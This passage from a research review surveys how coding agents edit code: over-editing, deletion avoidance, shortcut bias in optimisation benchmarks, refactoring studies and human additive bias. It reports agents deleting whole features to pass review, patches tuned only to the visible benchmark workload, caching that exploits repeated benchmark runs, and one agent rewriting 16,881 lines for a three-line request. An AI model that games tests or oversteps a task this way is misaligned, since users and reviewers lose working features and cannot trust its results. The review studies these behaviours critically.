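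The scaffold also strongly affects how many lines a model changes. In the same data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet changed 18% more lines than the developers when it ran in Agentless, which takes the model through a fixed series of steps. In SWE-agent, where the model chooses its own steps, it changed 1,009% more lines than the developers, and most of its patches included test or reproduction edits. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) reports a similar contrast, with fixed-workflow agents averaging 22 to 23 lines per patch, compared with about 38 for developers. SWE-agent averaged between 102 and 246 lines and added up to two new files per patch.

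The largest study of newer models finds much less bloat in the code itself. Goel, Steenhoek and Hu (2026), in *How Much Do Coding Agents Over-Edit, and Why?*, analysed 6,728 successful patches by 18 models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, all running in GitHub's Copilot CLI. The median model changed 2.33 times as many lines as the developer, but the ratio was 1.09 outside the test files and 0.86 for code alone. Of the edits that the benchmark's tests didn't require, 61% were changes to test files and 13% were documentation, both of which many reviewers would welcome.

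Goel and colleagues also tested whether the code in each patch was necessary. They split a patch into blocks of changed lines, undid one block at a time and ran the tests again. If the tests still passed, the block was unneeded. On average, 88.7% of the blocks in a model's patch were needed, compared with 86.4% in a developer's patch.

The models' small lead depends on the tests, which miss some useful behaviour. Under a stricter check, an untested block also counts as needed if it makes the program behave as it does with the developer patch. The models then score 92.5% and the developers 97.0%, but this check favours the developers because their own patch sets the standard. If a block counts as needed whenever it changes the program's behaviour, the models are slightly ahead again, 97.8% to 97.0%. It's therefore hard to tell from this study whether models or developers write more unnecessary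 code.

Whichever check they use, the method can't detect deletion avoidance. In the heading example, undoing the guard makes the test fail, so the guard counts as needed. The old line that the guard bypasses isn't part of the patch, so the method doesn't check whether it should have been removed. A model could get a perfect score and still leave every obsolete line in place. The results of Goel and colleagues are good evidence that new models don't pad most of their bug fixes with useless code, but they don't contradict the deletion-recall results.

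### When models delete too much

Models do sometimes delete code. In an experiment from *Fixed or Deleted?* (2026), agents received pull requests (proposed changes to a project) containing a new feature with a defect, and were told to fix any problems that the pull request introduced. Agents working alone deleted the whole feature in 31 of 125 runs with Claude Sonnet and 13 of 125 with Claude Haiku.

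Deleting the feature removes the defect and is the quickest way to get a clean review. The task differs from most SWE-bench issues because the faulty code is new, so the rest of the project is less likely to depend on it. When an external checker reported to the agents that they had removed a feature, deletions fell to 2 for Sonnet and 7 for Haiku.

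## When asked to make code faster, do models change the algorithm?

Models sometimes change the algorithm, but they also often add a cache or a special path that speeds up one case and leave the slow method in place for everything else. Optimisation is a good test of additive bias because timing a program can reveal leftover code that ordinary tests miss, such as the slow loops behind the cache in the duplicate-records example.

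### Four benchmarks

Most optimisation benchmarks start from changes that made real projects faster. The agent gets the code from before the change, and researchers compare its speedup with that of the programmer who made the change, whom they call the expert.

*GSO* (Shetty, Jain and colleagues, 2025) contains 102 such tasks from ten projects, including the numerical library NumPy and the data-table library pandas. The median expert change is 108 lines, compared with 6 in SWE-bench Verified. The agent sees only one of the performance tests. It solves a task if its patch gives correct results and reaches at least 95% of the expert's speed.

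Ma, Hashemi and colleagues (2025), in *SWE-fficiency*, use 498 tasks from nine Python projects. The agent sees the same slow program, or workload, that the researchers later time. Its patch must also pass the project's existing tests of the code that the expert changed. The score for each task is the speedup ratio:

SR = speedup from the model's patch / speedup from the expert's patch

If the expert makes a workload 5 times as fast and the model makes it 1.2 times as fast, the ratio is 1.2/5, or 0.24. A patch that breaks a test counts as no speedup, so the ratio in this example would be 1/5, or 0.2.

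Each of the 140 tasks in *SWE-Perf* (2025) names the functions to optimise and measures speed by timing the project's own unit tests. However, the benchmark's expert patches are a poor standard of comparison. Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Are Performance-Optimization Benchmarks Reliably Measuring Coding Agents?*, reran the patches on four types of cloud machine, and only 48 of the 140 beat the original code every time. The median patch changed the running time by 0.03%.

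*Accelerate Bench* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026), the newest of the four, has no expert patches. It gives agents eight hours to speed up each of 32 scientific applications, then times the result on inputs the agents haven't seen. The score is the share of running time saved, so a correct program that runs twice as fast scores 50%.

### How far behind the experts are models?

Shetty and colleagues tested six models on the GSO tasks in 2025, and the best, Claude 4.0, solved fewer than 5% of them. By April 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 had reached 41%, according to Chen and colleagues.

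On SWE-fficiency, the best of 15 models was Claude Opus 4.5, with an overall ratio of 0.225. That sounds as if it typically achieved less than a quarter of the expert's speedup, but the overall figure is a harmonic mean, which gives very low values enormous weight. Suppose a model matches the expert on 497 tasks and achieves nothing on one task that the expert made 1,000 times as fast. Its ratio on that task is 0.001, and its overall score is

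498 / (497 + 1/0.001) = 0.33

A single missed opportunity has cut the score by two-thirds. In the eight submissions Chen and colleagues examined, the worst ten tasks carried between 58.5% and 82.8% of the weight. The median ratio was 0.986 for Opus 4.5 and 1.006 for Opus 4.6, so on a typical task their code was about as fast as the expert's.

The breakdown by Ma and colleagues is consistent with this. Of Opus 4.5's patches, 43% beat the expert's, 47% improved on the original code without beating the expert's, and 10% broke a test or made the code slower. Models did worst on tasks where the expert had found a very large speedup, but the length of the expert's patch made little difference. If the main problem were that models avoid large rewrites, they should have done worse on tasks with long expert patches.

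Models also often edit the wrong functions, which leaves the algorithm in the slow ones unchanged. For successful patches by four older models, Ma and colleagues traced about 70% of the expert's speedup to functions that the model hadn't sped up.

Newer models do well on Accelerate Bench, although the benchmark has no expert baseline. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cut running time by 67.4% on average and made 23 of the 32 applications at least twice as fast. GPT-6 Astra cut it by 47.2%.

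### Shortcuts and new algorithms

Ma and colleagues describe a "shortcut bias" in the patches they read. Models add caches, early exits and checks for easy cases, while experts make each step faster, for example by moving a loop into compiled code. Some patches fit only the workload that the agent could see. In one, a function that should apply a calculation to groups of rows returned the table unchanged.

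Shetty and colleagues publish twelve model patches with comments on what the expert did instead. Eight of the patches appear below, sorted by hand into additive and restructuring edits.

| Code to speed up | Model's edit | Expert's edit | Kind of model edit | Matched the expert? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Date formatting in pandas | Fast path for months in the default format | Faster formatting for every type of period | Additive | No |
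| Text padding in NumPy | Fast path for inputs of matching shape | New compiled padding functions | Additive | No |
| Image blending in Pillow | Two compiler flags | Hand-written instructions that process several pixels at once | Additive | No |
| Network writes in Tornado | Direct write when no other data is waiting | New buffer structure | Additive | Yes |
| Key lookup in pandas | Cache and fast path for exact keys | Faster search for all lookups | Mainly additive | Yes |
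| Sorting in pandas | Direct call to a NumPy sorting function | Cleaner shared sorting code | Restructuring | Yes |
| Frame counting in Pillow | New way to traverse the file | Simple check | Restructuring | Yes |
| Index search in pandas | Count matches first, then reserve the exact memory | Better growth pattern for the arrays | Restructuring | Yes |

The date-formatting patch is the optimisation version of Guard-and-Go. It saves the original function under another name and replaces it with a new one that formats months itself and passes every other request to the original. The hidden tests also covered days and other periods, so the patch produced no measurable speedup.

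Adding a library call can be an additive edit or a restructuring one. The sorting patch restructures the code because it replaces the route through pandas' own helper code with a direct call to NumPy. If the model had called NumPy only for short tables and kept the old route for the rest, the patch would have been additive.

The table can't show how common each kind is, because the researchers chose the examples to illustrate particular successes and failures.

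### One task, two patches

Ma and colleagues illustrate shortcut bias with a pandas task that Claude 3.7 Sonnet and an expert both attempted. It concerns columns stored in Arrow, a compact format that records separately which values are missing. When a user compares two such columns, each entry in the result is true, false or missing. pandas has to convert this into two plain arrays, one for the true and false values and one that marks the missing entries. In simplified form, the original code was:

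```python
objects = column.to_numpy()
return BooleanArray.from_sequence(objects)
```

A NumPy array of true and false values cannot hold a missing value, so if any entry is missing, `to_numpy` creates an array of general Python objects, which is much slower to build and process. The next line has to inspect these objects to find the missing entries.

The expert fills the gaps before the conversion:

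```python
if column.null_count > 0:
    values = fill_null(column, False).to_numpy()
    missing = column.is_null().to_numpy()
else:
    values = column.to_numpy()
    missing = np.zeros(len(column), dtype=bool)
return BooleanArray(values, missing)
```

The model converts the column first:

```python
if column.null_count == 0:
    values = column.to_numpy().astype(bool)
    return BooleanArray(values, np.zeros(len(column), dtype=bool))
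values = column.to_numpy().astype(bool)
missing = column.is_null().to_numpy()
return BooleanArray(values, missing)
```

The two versions do nearly the same work unless the column has missing entries. When it does, the expert's version fills the gaps with `False` while the data is still in Arrow, so `to_numpy` can produce a plain array directly. The separate `missing` array still records where the gaps were. The model's version skips the slow inspection at the end, but it still builds the array of Python objects and then converts it to booleans.

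The expert's patch made the workload 20.5 times as fast and the model's made it 2.3 times as fast, about 0.11 of the expert's speedup. The patches barely differ in speed on complete columns, so the workload almost certainly contains missing entries.

This pair is weaker evidence of additive bias than the label "shortcut" suggests. Both patches handle complete columns separately, and both delete the call to `from_sequence`. The model replaced the old conversion for every column, so its edit is a partial restructuring. Claude 3.7 Sonnet also had the lowest score of the 15 models, so its patch may not be typical of what stronger models write.

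### Models that changed the algorithm

In the frame-counting patch in the table, OpenAI's o4-mini found a better algorithm than the expert did. A TIFF image file can contain several pictures, called frames, and each frame's header gives the position of the next. Pillow, an image library, counted the frames by loading them one after another. According to Shetty and colleagues, the work grew with the square of the number of frames. The expert only added a simple check, while o4-mini replaced the loop with one that reads only the position of the next header, jumps there and adds one to the count. With o4-mini's patch, the work grows in proportion to the number of frames.

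The best evidence beyond single examples comes from Chen and colleagues, who looked at ten public submissions for each of 450 GSO and SWE-fficiency tasks. On 384 tasks, at least one submission matched or beat the expert. For the other 66, the researchers had GPT-5.5 assign one optimisation category each to the fastest model patch and the expert's patch. Experts had changed the algorithm in 31 of these tasks, and the model's patch was in the same category in 21 of them. When the expert had reduced memory use, the categories matched in only 3 of 12 tasks.

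So even on tasks where every submission fell short, the fastest patch usually changed the algorithm when the expert's did. This doesn't show what a typical patch does, because choosing the fastest of ten favours patches with a better algorithm. The categories are also broad, and a patch labelled as an algorithm change may still keep the old algorithm as a fallback.

Model patches usually fell short of the expert's speedup even when they made the same kind of change. Among the 66 tasks, patches in the expert's category reached a median of 89.8% of the expert's speedup, compared with 81.1% for patches in a different category. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents often find a useful idea but don't apply it widely or carefully enough.

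Agents also tend to stop early. When they fell short of the expert on SWE-fficiency, they had typically stopped after 30 to 50 of the 100 actions allowed. It isn't clear that more effort would have helped, since o4-mini solved only 5.7% of GSO tasks even when Shetty and colleagues gave it a written plan of the expert's optimisation.

Newer models also show signs of changing the algorithm. In three runs on Accelerate Bench, GPT-6 Astra made an equation-solving program 29 to 37 times as fast, whereas better build settings alone gave no improvement. Liu and colleagues note that a direct solver works for the equations in this task, so the model may have replaced the original iterative solver with a direct one. Such a change would depend on the structure of these particular equations, so restructuring can be as specific to one workload as a fast path is.

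### When a shortcut is the right optimisation

Experts add shortcuts as well. Ma and colleagues point to a change that NumPy's maintainers accepted because it sped up operations on small arrays, even though it made those on large arrays slightly slower. Many programs spend their time on small arrays, so the change was worthwhile.

Liu and colleagues measured the value of individual changes in one program, a simulator of quantum circuits that DeepSeek-V4-Flash had optimised. They switched three changes on and off in every combination:

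- The program sends more circuits to a fast exact simulator.
- It loads some large libraries only when it needs them.
- It stores a computed state and reuses it.

By itself, delaying the loading of the libraries made the program only 1.01 times as fast, because it still needed them for most of its work. Once the fast simulator handled more circuits, the program could often avoid loading the libraries, and the same delay made it over six times as fast. Together, the two changes made the program about 9.6 times as fast. The fast path and the cache for the computed state are both additive edits, but the cache gave no measurable speedup.

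The key-lookup patch in the table, which includes a cache, matched the expert on a test that repeats its lookups ten times.

Caching can inflate benchmark scores because designers run the same workload several times to get a reliable average. A patch can store the answer on the first run and reuse it on the others. Ma and colleagues reject patches that do this, and Shetty and colleagues changed their tests after models exploited repeated calls. *PERFOPT-Bench* (2026) also reports that some large speedups came from shortcuts that work only in the benchmark. Precautions against caching make the scores more trustworthy, but they may exclude real tasks where a cache is the best solution.

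SWE-fficiency's scoring is more lenient toward fast paths. The agent can see the exact workload used to score its patch, so a patch that speeds up only that input can earn full marks if the project's tests still pass. A model that adds a fast path may therefore be responding sensibly to the task it was given.

### No study counts additive against restructuring edits

None of these studies reports how often models add a shortcut and how often they replace the slow code. Ma and colleagues give examples of shortcut bias but no rate. Shetty and colleagues report that o4-mini made trivial changes instead of substantial improvements in nearly 30% of its runs. But o4-mini also assigned these labels, and it had information on whether each run had matched the expert, which may have influenced the labels.

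Shetty and colleagues also found that in over 60% of failed runs, the model edited at most 15% as many lines as the expert did. But a patch's size alone doesn't show whether it is additive, and the expert's line count includes some formatting and documentation.

Liu and colleagues come closest to counting the techniques used in whole submissions. They had a language model label 476 final programs written by five agents. It found changes to the computation or reuse of earlier results in 225 programs, parallel or vector processing in 132, and changes to the build settings in 40. The largest category combines new algorithms with caching, so it doesn't show how often the agents changed the algorithm.

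The data for a proper count already exists. Ma and colleagues had a language model sort the expert patches into categories that separate better algorithms from caching. Sorting the models' patches the same way would show whether models use caches more often than experts do on the same tasks. Researchers would still have to check whether each patch removed the slow code or left it as a fallback.

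## Are models unable to restructure code, or merely disinclined?

The answer seems to differ between deletion and restructuring. The best models can delete code accurately when somebody marks the exact lines, but often misjudge how much to delete when given only a description. One mid-sized model restructured code far more once a tool pointed out specific faults, so it had at least some ability to restructure that it didn't use by default. Neither experiment tests what models do when a request leaves open the choice between adding and deleting.

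### What each explanation predicts

A plain instruction to delete or restructure code should change a model's edits if the model is able to do this but adds code by default. If it lacks the ability, it will try and fail.

Explicit instructions are an imperfect test of whether a model is unable or merely disinclined to restructure code, because an instruction can supply information as well as a goal. "Delete the old code instead of bypassing it" gives only a goal, while "Delete lines 40 to 52" also gives the code's location. If the line numbers help and the goal alone doesn't, the model's main obstacle was finding the code to delete, not its default tendency to add code. That is also a lack of ability, but a narrower one than being unable to delete code.

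### CanItDelete: tasks with nothing to add

To build CanItDelete, a deletion-only benchmark, Ebrahimi and colleagues searched the histories of 200 popular Python and JavaScript projects and found 79,074 file edits that only removed lines. They kept the 200 hardest as tasks, judging difficulty by file length, the number of deleted lines and the number of separate places to cut. The median task has an eight-word request and a 1,551-line file with 34 lines to delete in four places.

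The model gets the complete file and the request. A program then checks that all the target code is gone, not just commented out, and that the rest still matches the developer's version.

Suppose the request is "Remove support for CSV export". The model has to delete the CSV branch in the export function, the function that writes the file, a menu entry and a setting. It can fail in several ways:

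- Partial deletion: it removes the branch but leaves the function that writes the file.
- Add-and-retain: it keeps the CSV code and adds a check that stops anyone from reaching it, much like Guard-and-Go.
- Over-deletion: it also removes a text-quoting function that other export formats need.

Across twelve models, success rates ranged from 18.0% for Qwen3-30B to 79.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 74.0%, and the four best open-weight models scored between 65% and 67%.

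Some of the target code remained in 69.8% of the failures. In the published breakdown, add-and-retain and partial deletion each make up about a quarter of all failures, and over-deletion slightly more. These shares don't clearly support Ebrahimi and colleagues' claim that add-and-retain is the dominant failure. For Opus 4.8, partial deletion accounts for 40% of failures and add-and-retain for only 12%. The distinction between the two matters because a model that deletes three of the four pieces has overlooked something or misread the scope, rather than chosen to add code instead.

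Newer models also fail differently from older ones. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.6 Sol, the number of tasks with incomplete deletions fell from 114 to 20, while the number of edits that removed all the target code but damaged or changed something else rose from 14 to 32.

### Four prompts, each with more help

Ebrahimi and colleagues then gave five of the models four versions of each task. Each version keeps the help from the one before and adds something:

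1. The short request alone.
2. An explicit instruction to remove the code completely, with a ban on guards, fallbacks, commented-out code and replacement code.
3. The names of the functions or regions that contain the code.
4. The exact lines to delete, with an instruction to leave everything else alone.

| Model | Request alone | + explicit instruction | + regions | + exact lines |
|---|---|---|---|---|
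| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.6% | 79.8% | 82.7% | 97.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 74.0% | 72.0% | 74.0% | 80.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 67.0% | 67.0% | 68.5% | 85.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 66.5% | 64.0% | 73.5% | 87.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.0% | 27.5% | 27.0% | 56.5% |

The Opus figures cover only 173 tasks, because technical failures left the others without a usable answer to every prompt.

The explicit instruction changed success by −2.5 to +2.5 percentage points, or at most five tasks in either direction, which could easily be chance. Success was 0 to 7 points higher than with the original request when the regions were named, and 6.5 to 31.5 points higher when the exact lines were given.

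The exact lines mostly cured one kind of failure:

| Model | Target code left behind: request alone → exact lines | Target gone, but edit invalid: request alone → exact lines |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.5% → 0.6% | 6.9% → 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10.0% → 3.0% | 16.0% → 16.5% |
| MiniMax-M3 | 18.0% → 3.0% | 15.0% → 12.0% |
| GLM-5.2 | 15.0% → 3.0% | 18.5% → 9.5% |
| Qwen3-235B | 54.5% → 17.5% | 20.5% → 26.0% |

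Even when given the exact lines to delete, GPT-5.6 Sol failed 39 of 200 tasks. In 33 of those failures, it removed all the target code, and it mostly failed by also deleting code outside the marked lines or adding code. Some of these extra edits may be reasonable, since a programmer might also remove an import that a deletion left unused, but the model had been told to leave everything else alone.

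### Is the problem "control" or capability?

Ebrahimi and colleagues conclude that current models "lack control rather than capability". They infer that models had understood the request, because the explicit instruction made no difference, and that models can carry out a deletion when given its boundaries, because providing the exact lines made a large difference.

The distinction between inability and disinclination is weaker than it looks. Finding every piece of a feature in a 1,500-line file and stopping where the feature ends are both capabilities, and Ebrahimi and colleagues describe them as distinct ones elsewhere in the paper. When the exact lines to remove are marked, the model has to do little more than reproduce the file without them. Opus 4.8 can do this almost perfectly, but Qwen3-235B still failed 43.5% of the time, which looks like inability.

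The prompts also can't rule out that models add code by default. Even the shortest version asks the model to remove something, so a further instruction to delete adds little. A bug report, by contrast, usually describes a symptom without specifying the fix.

The ban on guards also could not have helped the strongest models much. Opus 4.8 failed by add-and-retain on roughly 5 of 200 tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol on roughly 11, so even a ban that worked every time would have raised their success rates by only about 2.5 and 5.5 percentage points. Qwen3-235B had more room to improve, since it failed this way on about 50 tasks, but the ban gained it only five successes.

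The absolute scores are a poor guide to how well models handle everyday deletions, because the researchers chose the hardest cases. GPT-5.6 Sol also drafted the requests, which may have made them easier for it to follow.

### Which refactorings do agents perform in real projects?

Restructuring is harder to test because there is no fixed set of lines to compare with. One approach is to look at what agents already do. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Refactoring*, ran RefactoringMiner on 14,998 commits by coding agents in 1,613 Java projects. In 3,907 of them, the tool found refactorings and the commit message also suggested that refactoring was intended. The researchers compared the refactorings in these commits with published figures for human developers:

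| What the refactoring changes | Example | Agents | Humans |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the outside of a method, field or class, such as its name | Rename a method | 52.4% | 54.9% |
| Both the outside and the code within | Extract part of a method into a new one | 20.0% | 20.7% |
| Only the code within | Rename a variable | 27.6% | 24.4% |

At this level, agents and humans are very similar, but they differ somewhat in which refactorings they make and why. Renaming variables makes up 7.6% of the agents' refactorings and 3.3% of the humans'. Only 1.1% of the agents' commits were mainly meant to remove duplicated code, compared with 13.7% for humans. This second comparison is shaky because a language model inferred the agents' motives from commit messages and similar data, while the human figure comes from older research on developers at Microsoft.

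The agents' refactorings usually left the number of known design problems unchanged (the median change was zero). Their larger structural changes did have an effect. For instance, extracting a subclass shortened the original class by a median of 87.5 lines, although some of that code moved into the new class.

These results show that agents can restructure real code. The projects merged 86.9% of the pull requests, so someone found most of the changes acceptable. The results don't show how often agents restructure code on their own initiative, because a developer may have asked for the exact refactoring. OpenAI's Codex wrote 89.3% of the commits, so the figures mainly describe one product.

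### Refactoring with and without a list of faults

In *From Cosmetic to Structural*, Hagatulah, Borg and Söderberg (2026) had an agent refactor each of 24,620 programming-contest solutions twice. The agent used Qwen3-Coder-30B, an open-weight model small enough to run on a single graphics card. In the basic run, the prompt asked the agent to look for problems itself and to make the code easier to maintain without changing its behaviour.

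In the guided run, the agent had the same goal but could also use a tool from CodeScene, a company that sells code analysis. The tool lists and locates a file's "code smells", which are signs of poor design such as an overlong function, and scores the file from 1 to 10. The agent could edit the file, check it again and continue.

The researchers call a refactoring effective if the code still compiles, passes its tests, which the agent never saw, and scores higher than before.

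| Result | C++ | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effective refactorings, basic → guided | 17.6% → 42.8% | 33.6% → 54.8% | 34.4% → 60.3% |
| Files that passed their tests, basic → guided | 62.1% → 59.8% | 77.2% → 68.6% | 82.4% → 78.7% |
| Method extraction as a share of all refactorings, basic → guided | Not measured | 6.4% → 45.2% | 5.1% → 24.1% |

The effect sizes (Cohen's g) are 0.32 for C++, 0.24 for Java and 0.30 for Python. Cohen's g covers only the files where one run was effective and the other wasn't, and measures how far those files are from an even split between the two runs. A value of 0.32 means the guided run was the effective one for 82% of them. Researchers usually call anything above 0.25 large.

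The shares in the last row slightly exaggerate the change because the guided agent also renamed far fewer variables. The number of Java extractions roughly tripled, from about 11,000 to 35,000.

Hagatulah and colleagues infer that the model could already restructure code, but that this ability stayed "latent" until the agent had concrete targets. The basic and guided runs used the same model on the same files, so the tool can't have taught the model to split functions. Part of the improvement in the score is less impressive because the agent was working towards the same score that the researchers used to judge it, and one of the researchers works for CodeScene. But RefactoringMiner, which doesn't use that score, also found many more extractions in the guided runs.

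The experiment doesn't show whether the tool changed the agent's default or gave it information it couldn't work out itself, because the guided agent got a diagnosis, a location and repeated feedback together. Telling the agent to split long functions instead of renaming variables, in a third run without the tool, could have helped distinguish the two. A model that writes working programs can probably recognise an overlong function, so a default towards easy edits seems the more likely explanation in simple cases like this.

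The guided agent's ability also had clear limits. It broke more programs than the basic agent, and its new functions often had too many parameters. In Java, the number of functions with this problem rose from 1,080 to 4,825. On badly written files, the guided agent was less likely than the basic one to produce an effective refactoring. The estimated quality score at which the two were equally likely to do so was 4.9 for C++, 5.9 for Java and 7.1 for Python. These thresholds are rough, since only ten Python files scored below 6 and crashes in the tool's server caused some of the C++ failures.

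The experiment also provides little evidence about replacing an algorithm, because both prompts prohibited changes to the program's logic. In one logged session, the agent failed three times to fix a code smell in a search function, then stopped because it judged that a fix would require a different algorithm.

### When agents refactor during a bug fix

Developers complain that agents restructure code too much, which seems odd if agents need detailed guidance to restructure it. *Refactoring Runaway* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that changed 16,881 lines in 89 files in response to an issue requesting the removal of three lines of dead code.

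Their data suggest that such cases are unusual. They studied 3,691 agent patches and 128 developer patches for the same 128 Java issues, none of which mainly asked for refactoring. Refactorings appeared in 21.4% of the agent patches and 36.7% of the developer patches. The agents averaged 0.66 refactorings per patch and the developers 1.75. Only the developer refactored in 25.5% of the comparisons, and only the agent did in 10.7%.

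The agents' refactorings also tended to be smaller. Agents most often extracted a variable, which gives a name to part of an expression, while developers most often extracted a method. Tian and colleagues report that agents used 73 types of refactoring and developers used 46, but there were 29 times as many agent patches as developer patches, so rare types had more chances to appear.

The studies are compatible because agents usually restructure less than developers but occasionally restructure far too much. The scaffold also affects how often agents refactor, with SWE-agent averaging 1.19 refactorings per patch and OpenHands 0.26.

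Tian et al. and Hagatulah et al. both cite Horikawa et al. as evidence that agents' refactoring is mostly superficial. In the current version of that study, agents' refactoring differs only slightly from humans'. Tian et al. quote a much lower count of refactorings (15,451) than the current version does (32,611), so the description of agents' refactoring as superficial may come from an earlier version.

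Tian and colleagues also found signs that agents aren't very good at refactoring. Patches with a refactoring had 58% lower odds of compiling, after adjustment for task difficulty, patch size and other factors. When the refactoring changed a method, the odds of resolving the issue were 78% lower. Patches with a refactoring that removed something, such as a parameter, had 4.6 times higher odds of resolving the issue, but there were only 114 of them. These are correlations, and the hardest parts of an issue may lead an agent to change methods in the first place. All twelve models in the study, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, are more than a year old, so current models may break less code.

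In one task, the additive edit was the right one. The task was to let a Java library that reads JSON data update an existing object instead of creating a new one. The developer's patch and all 22 successful agent patches added new versions of two methods, with an extra parameter, and left the old ones in place. Three agents refactored methods instead, and their patches didn't compile. One of them had added the parameter to an existing method, whose original form the library still needed.

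### What this means for deletion and for restructuring

Models' clearest weakness in deletion is judging how much code to delete. Weaker models sometimes fail even when the boundaries are marked. Models may also keep code by default, and the Guard-and-Go patches from ordinary bug fixes are better evidence for this than CanItDelete. Ebrahimi and colleagues found that a small model deleted more after training on deletion examples, but the training could have either improved its skill or changed its default.

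A more direct test would be to repeat the same bug fixes with one sentence added to the prompt: "If the fix makes old code unnecessary, remove it." If deletion recall rose sharply, a default habit of leaving old code in place would be a better explanation than inability. Ebrahimi and colleagues added removal checks to the grading of SWE-bench Verified but left the prompts unchanged, so their work doesn't settle the question.

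Models' default behaviour seems to limit restructuring more than their ability does, at least when the task is to split a long function into shorter ones. Ability becomes the limit when the code is tangled or when other parts of a program depend on the method being changed. The best experimental evidence comes from one 30-billion-parameter model working on short, self-contained programs. The optimisation results are more informative about stronger models, and in those results the fastest submissions usually changed the algorithm when the expert did.

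## Is this the same habit that people show?

People often add something when removing something would be simpler, and several language models have done the same in experiments unrelated to code. But the models' results vary a lot from task to task, and nobody has shown that the habit has the same cause in people and models. Reminding people that they may remove things reduces the habit, and the same reminder could be tested on models.

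### The Lego roof and the green squares

The research on people began with a toy bridge that Leidy Klotz, an engineer, was building with his three-year-old son. Its two support towers had different heights. Klotz reached for a block to add to the shorter one, but his son was already taking a block off the taller one, as Klotz recalls in a post about *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*. Klotz then tried a copy of the bridge on students who came to see him, and all of them added a block.

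Adams, Converse, Klotz and colleagues (2021) tested this observation in eight experiments. In one, a Lego roof rested on a single pillar at one corner of a building. Participants had to make the roof strong enough to hold a brick, and each block they added cost 10 cents. Most of them added pillars, according to *Adding is favoured over subtracting in problem solving* (Meyvis and Yoon, 2021), a commentary published alongside the study in *Nature*. It was cheaper to remove the one pillar and let the roof lie flat on the building.

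In another task, participants had to make a 10 × 10 grid of green and white boxes symmetrical by switching the colour of individual boxes. They often added green boxes to the emptier side, even when removing them from the fuller side took fewer moves. The researchers also looked at suggestions that members of a university had sent to its incoming president. Only 11% involved removing an existing rule, practice or programme.

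These results alone don't reveal why people add. Adams and colleagues therefore varied the conditions, and found that people missed good subtractive solutions more often in three situations:

- The instructions didn't mention that they could remove things.
- They had only one attempt, and so less chance to notice that adding was working badly.
- They had to do something else at the same time that took up their attention, which psychologists call a higher cognitive load.

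### Did people overlook the option or reject it?

People may produce few subtractive solutions because they think of removing the pillar and decide against it, or because they never think of it. Adams and colleagues argue for the second explanation. In their account, people search memory for a way to improve something, additive ideas come up first, and the search stops once one seems good enough. The Week's *Why people systematically discard subtractive solutions* (2021) explains the distinction well, but the word "discard" in its headline implies the first explanation.

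The reminder's effect suggests that some participants hadn't thought of removing the pillar, because the reminder didn't make removal any cheaper or better. If they had already considered removal and disliked it, hearing that it was allowed should have made little difference. The effect of cognitive load also supports this explanation, since a distracted person has less attention to spare for a second idea.

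Meyvis and Yoon accept that people overlook subtraction but doubt that this is the only reason they add. They suggest that people expect less credit for removing something, because it seems less creative and may upset whoever made it. People may assume that existing features are there for a reason, or be reluctant to waste the effort that went into them. Participants may also have assumed that the researchers wanted them to add. In that case, the reminder worked by correcting a misunderstanding about the task rather than by bringing a forgotten option to mind.

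The assumption that existing features have a purpose is especially relevant to code. A programmer who finds an unexplained check in an unfamiliar project often has good reason to leave it alone, since another part of the program may depend on it.

### How well does the human result hold up?

In *More Instructions Make Fewer Subtractions*, Fischer, Winter and colleagues (2021) object that the tasks encouraged adding. The instructions always said "add or subtract", in that order. In three experiments, the version without a reminder mentioned the cost of adding pieces but didn't mention removing them. The Lego figure drew attention to the front of the building, away from the pillar at the back. The grids were 63% white on average, so green looked like the pattern and white like the background. Fischer and colleagues predict that people might prefer to "remove" green boxes if the same grids appeared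 on a green page. They concede that the background colour can't explain why cognitive load made a difference.

In 2022, Fillon and colleagues ran a direct replication of three of the eight experiments in *People systematically overlook subtractive changes*, and the paper's replication record lists the result as successful. Participants came up with 1,155 additive ideas and 297 subtractive ones, so about 80% were additive.

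Juvrud, Myers and Nyström (2024) got more mixed results in *People overlook subtractive changes differently depending on age, culture, and task*, a study of 58 adults in Sweden and the United States and 58 Swedish children aged 9 to 10. On grids that didn't suggest a familiar shape, adults added and removed about equally often. In the Lego task, they found a bias towards adding only when they counted solutions that both added and removed bricks as additive. Most of the people who only removed bricks were Swedish, and most of those who added were American. Children added more than adults did in the grid task.

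Juvrud and colleagues also tested one of the objections by having half of the instructions for the Lego task mention taking bricks away first. The order made no difference, but the samples were small, with 55 adults in the Lego task, so they could have missed a modest effect.

In one experiment, people played a computer game in which they opened doors by putting blocks on a platform or taking them off. Some players practised in rooms where adding a block opened the door, and others in rooms where removing one did. In the last room either method worked, and players tended to use the one they had practised. This suggests that a short run of experience can make people favour either adding or removing, at least within one game.

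People also find some kinds of removal easy. Meyvis and Yoon point out that when people imagine how an event could have turned out differently, they are more likely to undo something they did than to add something they failed to do. It isn't clear whether this extends from events to objects. If it does, people should find it easier to reverse a recent change than to remove an old feature. The coding agents that deleted an entire new feature to remove a defect in it are a loose parallel, although they may have just taken the quickest way to pass a review.

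### English text favours adding

A language model learns from text that people wrote, so it could pick up a human habit without having anything like a human memory. Winter, Fischer and colleagues (2023), in *More is Better*, looked for traces of the habit in English. They compared seven pairs of words in a large collection of American speech and writing from 1990 to 2012:

| Additive word | Subtractive word | How many times as frequent the additive word is |
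|---|---|---|
| addition | subtraction | 249 |
| add | subtract | 200 |
| increase | decrease | 7.4 |
| plus | minus | 7.8 |
| most | least | 4.3 |
| more | less | 2.4 |
| many | few | 1.7 |

The additive word also tends to come first when the two appear together. "Add and subtract" and "add or subtract" combined are 53.5 times as common as the same phrases in reverse order.

The top two rows exaggerate the difference because "subtract" is mostly an arithmetic word. In everyday English, the opposite of adding a pillar is removing it, taking it away or getting rid of it, and the table includes none of those phrases. Winter and colleagues switched to "removing" when they tested a language model, partly because "subtracting" is so rare.

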